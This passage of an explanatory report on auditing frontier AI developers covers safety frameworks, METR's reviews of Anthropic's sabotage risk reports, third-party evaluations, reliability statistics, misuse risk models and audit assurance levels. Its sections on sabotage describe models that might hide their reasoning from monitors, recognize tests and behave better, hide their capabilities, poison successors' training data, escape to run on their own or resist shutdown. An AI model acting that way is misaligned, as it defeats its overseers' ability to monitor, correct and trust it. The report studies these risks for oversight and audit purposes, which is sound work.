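OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. Its 2025 rewrite dropped the distinction between "low" and "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI also added research categories for models that hide their capabilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or resist shutdown. These are much closer to loss of control than self-improvement is, but they are not among the three categories that OpenAI tracks.

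Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the most critical threats. In April 2026 it added a new type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, and merged misalignment and AI research into one risk domain. Because the framework has been revised so often, auditors have to state in their opinions which version they used.

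### METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the best-documented outside review of a developer's risk claims. Anthropic had argued that "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, defining it as the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic's report therefore covered model failure but not misuse, such as helping novices make biological weapons.

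Anthropic described nine ways sabotage could happen, including a model poisoning the training data of its successors, escaping to run on its own, or distorting decisions in a major government. It then made three general claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
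- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

The review was a trial run. Anthropic (2025) stated that its policy did not yet depend on such a report, because Opus 4 had not crossed the relevant threshold.

METR worked on the review from August 20 to late October 2025. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous capability. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the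 increase in effective computing power from each model to the next.

The checklist led to one important correction. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave its intentions out. Anthropic first told METR that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. Two auditors with access to the training records would have had a good chance of catching the same error, because it concerned what the company had done.

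METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, both for Opus 4 and 4.1 and for future models within the report's scope. It still had three significant disagreements with the final version:

- Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal without ever writing about it, so the absence of suspicious reasoning was weaker evidence than Anthropic suggested.
- Opus 4 might recognize a test without saying so and behave better than usual, which would make the alignment tests less reliable.
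- Anthropic had not explained how it decided that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be too complex for the model.

METR also listed nine minor issues. For example, Anthropic had cited people's success in tricking Opus 4 into ignoring its rules as a sign of the model's limited ability. METR replied that this provides almost no evidence of how well a model handles complex tasks. An earlier draft of the review had listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and Anthropic addressed many of them before publication.

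METR's grades resembled a materiality judgment. An issue was "critical" if it was likely to change the report's main conclusion, "significant" if it created meaningful uncertainty without being likely to change that conclusion, and "minor" otherwise. Unlike in a financial audit, neither Anthropic nor METR had defined the threshold, "very low". METR could explain why it agreed, but another reviewer with the same files and a stricter idea of "very low" could have disagreed without making a mistake.

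Anthropic could check the review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, but made no changes. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers have given it access to models and let it use them for free.

### The reviews of 2026

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again doubted how well the alignment tests worked if the model could recognize them. Its confidence was based partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

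METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (spring 2026) was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

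Five of the 16 employees surveyed initially gave answers that implied more risk than the others' did. Anthropic contacted all five and then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR objected that contacting only those five could bias the result. The survey's opening sentence also told employees that the survey was one of Anthropic's main inputs for deciding on the threshold.

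METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. But it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish that conclusion, which is a more useful finding than the agreement itself.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review. It had the same right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter METR review based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic did not veto or redact either review. Still, an auditor who needs the client's permission to publish cannot offer readers much protection, because readers would never see a review that the client blocked.

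The terms changed in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. METR also examined Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

The first results of the wider access came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed their early warning threshold. The better access did not make the threshold any clearer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about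 it.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Financial auditors also keep their working papers private, but their readers can look up the accounting rules. METR's readers have to trust its judgment because they have neither the redacted evidence nor an agreed benchmark.

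### Do companies act on outside findings?

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Harvard's Belfer Center looked for public evidence that developers respond to outside evaluators' findings. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

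The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a credible hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate company response to 154 of those 179 (86%). Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

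The study counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific fix, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A developer that retrained its model after reading a report but didn't disclose it would count as not having responded, so the 86% figure doesn't show how often developers ignored findings. Outsiders face the same uncertainty about employers under New York's hiring law.

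An auditor with access to a developer's records could find out whether it had responded to adverse findings. If the developer had to log each finding, what it decided to do and the date of any fix, two auditors could check the log against the published reports and the model's release history. They would probably agree on whether the developer had responded, even if they disagreed on whether the fix was good enough. The Belfer study recommends formal rules for access, response, verification and follow-up, modeled on those in sectors such as aviation, medicine and finance.

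### Industry practice and compliance reviews

Developers see a more limited role for outsiders. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier model developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal safety work, to be used "where appropriate". It distinguishes three functions. Confirmation means checking whether the developer ran its tests properly and whether the results support its conclusions. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods, such as trying to break through a safeguard. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks.

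Confirmation is closest to an attestation engagement. Robustness testing resembles a direct engagement, but it needs a pass mark before it can support an opinion. Supplementation is mostly consulting, so the same assessor should not later give assurance on the result. The Forum acknowledges that assessors' results are hard to compare because technical standards are lacking. Its report does not cover checks on legal compliance.

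Aidan Homewood and co-authors have proposed a different service, the third-party compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) cites their work as finding little evidence of outside assurance that developers do so. Developers mostly commission tests of particular capabilities and obtain security certificates.

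Anthropic's admissions of October 2024 show what a compliance review could report. A reviewer who compared the promised test dates, techniques and safety buffer with the records would probably have found the same lapses without relying on the company to volunteer them. But such a review accepts the framework as written, so OpenAI could pass it by following its procedure for the biological threshold exactly, even if it set the bar for "meaningful" too high.

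### Safety cases compared with thresholds

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It breaks the conclusion into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) takes this form. Its misalignment section rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low.

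Supporters of safety cases can argue that a safety case gives an auditor more to check than a threshold does, because it shows the evidence behind the developer's verdict instead of only stating that the model is below the threshold. METR's reviews support this view. METR could identify the badly worded survey and the mistaken statement about training only because Anthropic had explained its reasoning and answered questions about it.

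But a safety case does not itself set the criteria for judging it. Unless the developer defines "very low", perhaps with a number, two reviewers can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the evidence meets that standard. The developer also chooses which dangers to discuss. The seventh claim in Anthropic's report is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that it has considered the dangers that matter. An auditor could disprove this by naming an important danger that Anthropic overlooked, but would struggle to confirm that there are none.

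METR's spring review suggests that auditors could ask whether the report's evidence supports its conclusion, rather than whether the risk is very low. METR's answer was that it did not. Auditors could answer this more modest question mainly from the report itself, while judging the risk requires evidence from all sources, including the public's experience with the model. They would still need common rules on what counts as adequate support, such as a minimum sample size for staff surveys and a requirement to publish how many people changed their answers.

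A safety case is therefore better subject matter for an audit, but the auditor also needs a threshold as the criterion for judging the claim it makes. For example, a developer could claim that its monitor reliably catches sabotage and set the criterion at 95 of 100 planted attempts. The auditor could then repeat the test and report on that part of the argument, leaving the overall conclusion about catastrophe to the developer and its critics.

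### Internal audit at three levels

Outside reviewers visit occasionally, while a company's internal auditors can check its controls throughout the year. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, which gives them some independence from the managers they examine. Gomez and colleagues propose that frontier developers set up this function, with an in-house team, outside specialists or a mixture. They compare audits at three levels:

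| Level | What auditors would examine | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether filters block harmful answers | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response and protection of model weights | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, and who can raise an alarm or override a safeguard | Slowly | Low | Low |

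Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about danger, but new ways of tricking a model can make their findings obsolete. Findings from audits of systems and governance stay valid longer, and these audits use skills that ordinary auditors already have. Two auditors are also more likely to reach the same conclusion, because an access log or a signed release decision leaves less room for interpretation than a capability score.

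An internal audit would help an outside auditor, who could test the internal team's work on a sample of controls instead of starting from scratch. It cannot replace an external audit, because its report goes to the board and the public may never see it.

One failure at Anthropic illustrates the value of system-level audits. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's filters against biological weapons requests were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report, where it also downgraded its own verdict from February. METR had reviewed the February report's section on automated research but not its sections on chemical and biological weapons. An auditor could have found the problem without knowing how much a model helps a novice, by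 listing every route by which people could reach the models and checking that the filter was on for each.

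## Putting numbers on AI failure and misuse

An auditor can confirm that a safety filter was on without estimating how much risk it removed. But regulators, insurers and customers often also want estimates of how likely a serious harm is and how bad it would be. Developers can partly estimate the risk of model failure by counting failures in tests. The likelihood of misuse is harder to estimate because it depends on people the developer doesn't know.

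### What a clean test record shows

If a developer runs *n* tests of a model and sees no failures, the true failure rate may still be above zero, because the tests may have missed a rare failure. The statistical "rule of three" gives an upper bound on the rate of about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

If the model fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

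(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small.

After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.03%. If people use the model a billion times, that rate would mean 300,000 failures. This is an upper bound, not a forecast, and the true number could be zero. To lower the bound to 300 failures, the developer would need ten million clean tests.

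Modest targets are much easier to test. A shop that can tolerate one wrong refund in 1,000 needs its AI agent to pass about 3,000 tests without an error, and two auditors who ran the same tests with the same scoring rules should reach similar results. They would still have to assess severity separately, because a wrong $5 refund and a deleted customer database each count as one failure.

### Independent tests and realistic tests

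The rule assumes that the tests are independent of one another and that they resemble real use. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI models.

Developers often produce large test sets by rewording a smaller set of questions. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 situations with 100 wordings each, and a model handles every wording of a situation the same way, the developer effectively has only 100 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses.

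Tests can also leave out the conditions that cause failures. If a model gives dangerous advice only after very long conversations, and every test is a single question, the developer could run a million tests without seeing the problem. An auditor could reduce this risk by drawing tests at random from logs of real use, but those logs come from an earlier model, and people may use the new one differently.

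METR warned that Claude Opus 4 might recognize tests and behave better in them. If a model does this, its clean record applies only to situations that look like tests, and running more tests would not extend that record to other situations.

Random samples are an especially poor guide to misuse, because attackers look for the requests a filter misses and can keep trying until they find one.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

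Engineers ran into these limits long before modern AI. Aviation rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that no existing method could show that a complex program was that reliable.

They considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours without one is:

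*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For a 50% chance of running a billion hours without failing, it would first have to be observed running without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults during testing has diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one command-and-control system, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold after nearly twelve times as much testing. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long period without failures before they can trust it.

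Other evidence helps less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded on all ten earlier projects, an observer who again starts with no opinion would put the chance of success on the next project at 11/12, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long failure-free test strengthens the case, but not dramatically.

AI developers can collect failure-free hours much faster by running thousands of copies of a model at once. But those hours count only if the tests are independent and realistic, and developers change their models often. An auditor could therefore support a claim that an agent makes fewer than one error in 1,000 refunds, but could not use tests alone to support a claim that its chance of causing a disaster is less than one in a billion.

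### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on misuse comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. They measured harm in dollars, which gives the nine models a common unit but leaves out deaths and psychological harm. Each model multiplies four factors:

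Expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers first estimate these factors assuming AI gives attackers no real help. The table shows this baseline for one scenario, in which criminal groups of about ten people break into medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom.

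| Factor | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 | Reports on ransomware gangs, narrowed by several assumptions |
| Attacks per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | Estimated working time, past attacks and the income a group needs |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | – | 6.4% | – | Separate estimates for each step |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 | Industry surveys, assuming 30% of victims pay |
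| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million | Estimates of victims' costs |

To estimate the 6.4%, the researchers break the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of what attackers do. The attackers must succeed at nine uncertain steps, including getting into the network (60%), running their own code (50%) and spreading to other machines (65%). The 6.4% is the product of the nine probabilities, each of which assumes that the attackers got through the previous step.

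Multiplying the most likely values in the table gives about 128 successful attacks and $104 million in damage a year. Changing only the number of groups to its low or high estimate changes the damage to $10 million or $417 million. These figures are rough because the most likely value of a factor can differ from its average. The researchers instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from its estimated range and shows the spread of the resulting totals.

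### From benchmark scores to damage

To account for AI, the researchers asked how each factor would change if criminals had a model that could solve a particular test problem. They considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and used two: Cybench, which contains 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. They ruled out many of the others because those benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model to grade the answers.

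Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario. For each factor and level of difficulty, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two. They then discussed their reasons and revised their answers. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security specialists.

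In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 increased expected damage, with the largest proportional increase in phishing. Expected damage fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, but part of the fall came from the method. Their ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the very high values that had raised the baseline average.

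Uncertainty was large even within one scenario. For ransomware attacks on medium-sized companies, the human experts' estimates of the increase in damage were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. The two groups mostly agreed on the chance that each step would succeed but differed on quantities such as the number of attackers. A few very high human estimates also pulled up the average, and the humans' uncertainty grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

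For an auditor, the weakest step is inferring real damage from a benchmark score. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray et al., 2025) acknowledges that no objectively verifiable data connects the two, so it relies on expert judgment. The paper points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully uses expert estimates of power plant risks. But AI models and criminals' methods change far more from year to year than a reactor does.

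The benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Once a model solves the hardest problem, the risk estimate cannot rise, even if the next model is much more useful to criminals. Models also reached the limit of most of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research.

SaferAI also assumes in its models that criminals can get around an AI model's safeguards, and it leaves out improvements in companies' defenses. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gains unrestricted access. An auditor could help set that factor by testing a developer's filters, but could not vouch for the number of criminals.

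### Limits on acceptable risk

An estimate becomes a criterion only when someone decides how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack that costs more than a set amount.

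Other industries already use risk thresholds. If a nuclear plant exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, British regulators treat that risk as unacceptable. They treat a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In many industries, companies must reduce risks between two such limits until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds address harm to society directly, while a capability threshold may restrict a harmless ability. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let developers compare biological and cyber risks and spend their safety budgets consistently. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate first and then decide it is acceptable.

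They also acknowledge that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, and that a general-purpose model can do harm in too many ways to list. A strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Someone would also have to decide how much risk the benefits of AI justify, which is a question of values. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds until estimates improve. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

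The spread in SaferAI's results supports this caution, because two auditors could each follow a sound method and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a regulator let a model add at most $50 million a year to expected damage in the ransomware scenario, where the rough baseline is $104 million. If one panel of experts expected the model to increase damage by 20%, the model would add $21 million and pass. If another panel expected damage to triple, the model would add $208 million and fail.

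Developers have made little progress toward numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers still mostly use capability thresholds. Many also consider only the risk a model adds, but measure it against different baselines, so their results are hard to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability for any specific risk. The Illinois law also gives no number for likelihood.

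### What insurers exclude

Insurers price uncertain losses, so their policies are a check on whether anyone can yet quantify AI risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office introduced three standard clauses that American insurers can add to general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

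By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed to use these clauses or their own versions, as Rosanes (2026) reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states by midyear. Filings do not show how many customers have lost cover, and Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Jergler in July that this might not become clear until policies came up for renewal.

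Cyber insurance or professional liability insurance (known as errors and omissions) may still pay for some AI losses, according to Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions were also spreading through errors and omissions policies by November. Some British insurers, by contrast, now state expressly that they cover AI, as Law360 reports in *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

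An exclusion is weak evidence about the size of a risk. An insurer might exclude AI because it lacks data on past claims, because one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once, or because few customers would pay the premium. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, says that insurers are adding AI exclusions to policies faster than they are adding AI coverage (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Kenneally has a commercial interest in that view, but the demand for such evidence suggests that insurers still lack enough of it. Regular outside tests such as AIUC-1's could provide some failure rates, but not the cost of each failure.

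The exclusions also show how an insurer can avoid specifying a risk. The standard clause defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. Because the clause excludes both failure and misuse, the insurer does not have to separate them or give a probability. People could still disagree about what "arising out of" covers. If a factory uses AI to draft a safety procedure, a manager approves it and a worker is later hurt, the insurer and the factory may dispute whether the injury arose out of the AI or the manager's decision.

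### Checking the estimate or checking the method

An auditor could be asked for an opinion either that SaferAI's ransomware estimate is right or that SaferAI produced it from its stated data using its stated method.

The second opinion is feasible, and an auditor could already find small errors in the published calculations. To estimate the number of criminal groups, SaferAI starts with 700 ransomware affiliates and assumes that a third are groups of the right size. It reports the result as 200, although a third of 700 is 233. It then narrows these to groups that attack medium-sized companies (40%), use both theft and encryption (40%) and break in through software flaws (29%), which leaves about ten. Its low and high estimates use 32% for the last step, without explanation. Neither discrepancy matters much, since starting with 233 groups would give about 11.

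Estimating the number of attacks per group takes more judgment. SaferAI calculated it in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and chose 200 because it gave the first more weight. An auditor could confirm that SaferAI explained this choice. But another analyst could reasonably choose 350, which would raise the expected damage by 75%, and the auditor would struggle to tell which figure is more accurate because most failed attacks go unrecorded.

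Financial auditors already give this more limited kind of opinion on forecasts. For an AI developer, the auditor should also ask whether the company consulted other experts and discarded their answers, since a company facing a risk threshold would have reason to prefer low estimates. The report could then give the full range of estimates and state that the auditor has no opinion on which is correct.

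Auditors might eventually be able to check the accuracy of forecasts for common harms. If a developer forecasts ransomware losses every year, an auditor could compare the forecasts with later insurance claims and police reports, and after several years could report whether the forecasts tend to be too low. Nobody can build up a similar record for an attack that might happen once in a century.

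## AI Assurance Levels and the 2026 White House accord

Auditors can report how closely they looked and what they had to take on trust, even when they cannot say how likely a disaster is. Brundage and colleagues based their January 2026 proposal for auditing frontier developers, the fullest so far, on this idea. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would use outside auditors or evaluators, but did not settle what standard would apply.

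### What auditors would examine

Under the proposal, auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Most outside testers today see only public information, so they cannot tell, for example, whether a developer withheld its worst results.

The proposal covers companies that develop general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best available. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability because they consider it a better guide to risk than training compute, the measure used in the Illinois and EU laws.

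The four categories of risk are broad. Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud and sexual images of children. Unintended system behavior ranges from an agent permanently deleting critical files to a model resisting human control. Information security covers theft of model weights or customer data, and social effects include emotional dependence on chatbots.

To check their risk categories for omissions, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. The categories covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out wider changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. An auditor can use the categories to decide where to look, but a category such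 as "intentional misuse" does not define how much misuse is too much.

The scope is also wider than some laws require. Brundage and colleagues judge that the California and New York laws cover only part of the first two categories, while the EU's Code of Practice covers both in full. An auditor using their scope in California could therefore examine a cyberattack that a criminal supervises step by step, which falls outside the state's definition of catastrophic risk.

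Several co-authors work for organizations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. Some of those organizations would benefit from a larger market for audits.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor can be right about a model and still give readers the wrong idea about its developer. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier system elsewhere, such as an internal tool with wider permissions.
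- The company changes a filter, a connected tool or another setting after the test.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model may refuse harmful requests in a chat but still do harm as an agent that takes many small steps.
- The company protects its public product well but its model weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters.

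Anthropic's 133 million contractor exchanges without a bioweapons filter illustrate the first problem. An auditor who tested only the public version of Claude would have found the filter working.

The proposal therefore has auditors examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Hardware records can reveal models the developer has not mentioned. If a developer can account for only 80% of the work its chips did last quarter, the auditor should ask whether the rest went into training an undisclosed model. Knowing how the company makes decisions helps the auditor judge its documents, since a safety report deserves less trust if its author's bonus depended on the release date.

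Assessing the whole company makes it harder to reach a single verdict. Two auditors could agree that a developer has strong filters, weak protection for its model weights and a good safety committee, but disagree about the overall verdict. Brundage and colleagues call for research on a standard way to combine such findings, possibly a safety case for the entire organization.

### The four levels

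The AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an auditor can have in a conclusion. At higher levels, the auditor has more access to the company and relies less on its unverified claims.

| Level | Duration | Access | Evidence | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | The auditor's own capability tests, some red-teaming and interviews with key staff | That the company's statements are largely true, including those about training |
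| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, records of computing use, unredacted safety documents and staff in several departments | Repeats of some company tests, longer red-teaming, and a check that the tested model is the one in use | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data, systems and decisions | Continuous monitoring, and reviews of major decisions as the company makes them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
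| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computing infrastructure, and inspections at short notice | Checks by several independent teams, including tests of the hardware | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at Level 1, $1 million or more at Level 2, and possibly several million dollars a year at Levels 3 and 4. They recommend Level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

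In January they considered Level 1 achievable immediately and expected Level 2 to be ready by the middle of 2026 if companies and others invested in it. Level 3 looked very difficult and Level 4 infeasible. They took the idea of very high assurance from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Evaluators may struggle even at the lower levels, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

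Some rules also become stricter at higher levels. At Level 2, auditors must disclose the terms of the engagement and observe waiting periods before moving between audit and industry jobs. At Level 3, someone other than the developer must pay the auditors. The Illinois law requires neither a waiting period nor outside payment.

The name "limited assurance" could mislead readers who know it from accounting, because Level 1 has no equivalent of the accountants' rule on suitable criteria. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at this level would not count as an audit under the standards of some other industries.

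The sample conclusions for each level depend on definitions from elsewhere. At Level 1, an auditor reports "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", but another auditor could run the same tests and disagree about what counts as "reliably" or "novel". At Level 2, the auditor confirms that the company followed its rule for releasing a model. This is easier to agree on, but the company wrote the rule. At Level 3, the auditor confirms that there were no secret training runs above "the agreed threshold", which requires prior agreement on a threshold.

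### Who would write the criteria

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to take criteria from developers' policies, regulations and industry best practice. They acknowledge that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. The AI Assurance Levels do not supply those standards, so an auditor could spend three years inside OpenAI and still not know how much help with a biological weapon counts as "meaningful".

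They also want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of only checking the developer's. This would stop a developer from choosing an easy test. But until auditors share a set of rules, it would also make the result depend more on which auditor the developer hired, much as it does for the EU's platforms.

One proposal for raising standards is an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The government would have final approval of its standards, and the body could discipline auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. Under the same proposal, a separate program would accredit auditors at several levels and in particular specialties.

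New York City's experience supports the idea of a specialist body. The city agency missed most of the potential violations that the state Comptroller found in published bias audits, and a specialist body might have caught them sooner. It could also have settled whether the EU's platform auditors may withhold a conclusion while a regulator is investigating.

The PCAOB sets rules only for auditors, while the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules that companies' figures must follow. An AI body like the PCAOB could make auditors more independent and thorough without helping them agree on whether a filter is good enough. It would also need the power to write safety criteria, or a second body would have to write them. Brundage and colleagues also want the PCAOB-like body to move as quickly as private companies, which would be hard if the government had to approve every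 standard.

Kim and colleagues offer a more practical starting point. Their prototype has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life, interview questions for each group, a "maturity matrix", and a report template. The matrix is a rubric of best practices, from deciding whether to build a system to monitoring it after release. Assessors interview people ranging from managers to members of affected communities, examine the data and test results, rate the system against the matrix and recommend improvements.

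They tried the prototype on the document-tagging and housing tools and interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that it was usable in different organizations and could identify problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

Kim and colleagues applied the prototype themselves, so these trials are weak evidence about whether two outside teams would give a system the same rating. They did not try to show that better processes cause better results, which they say would require longer studies across several fields. Strangers have little opportunity to cause harm with a document-tagging tool, so the trials also reveal little about how the method would handle misuse of a frontier model.

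### What six companies signed

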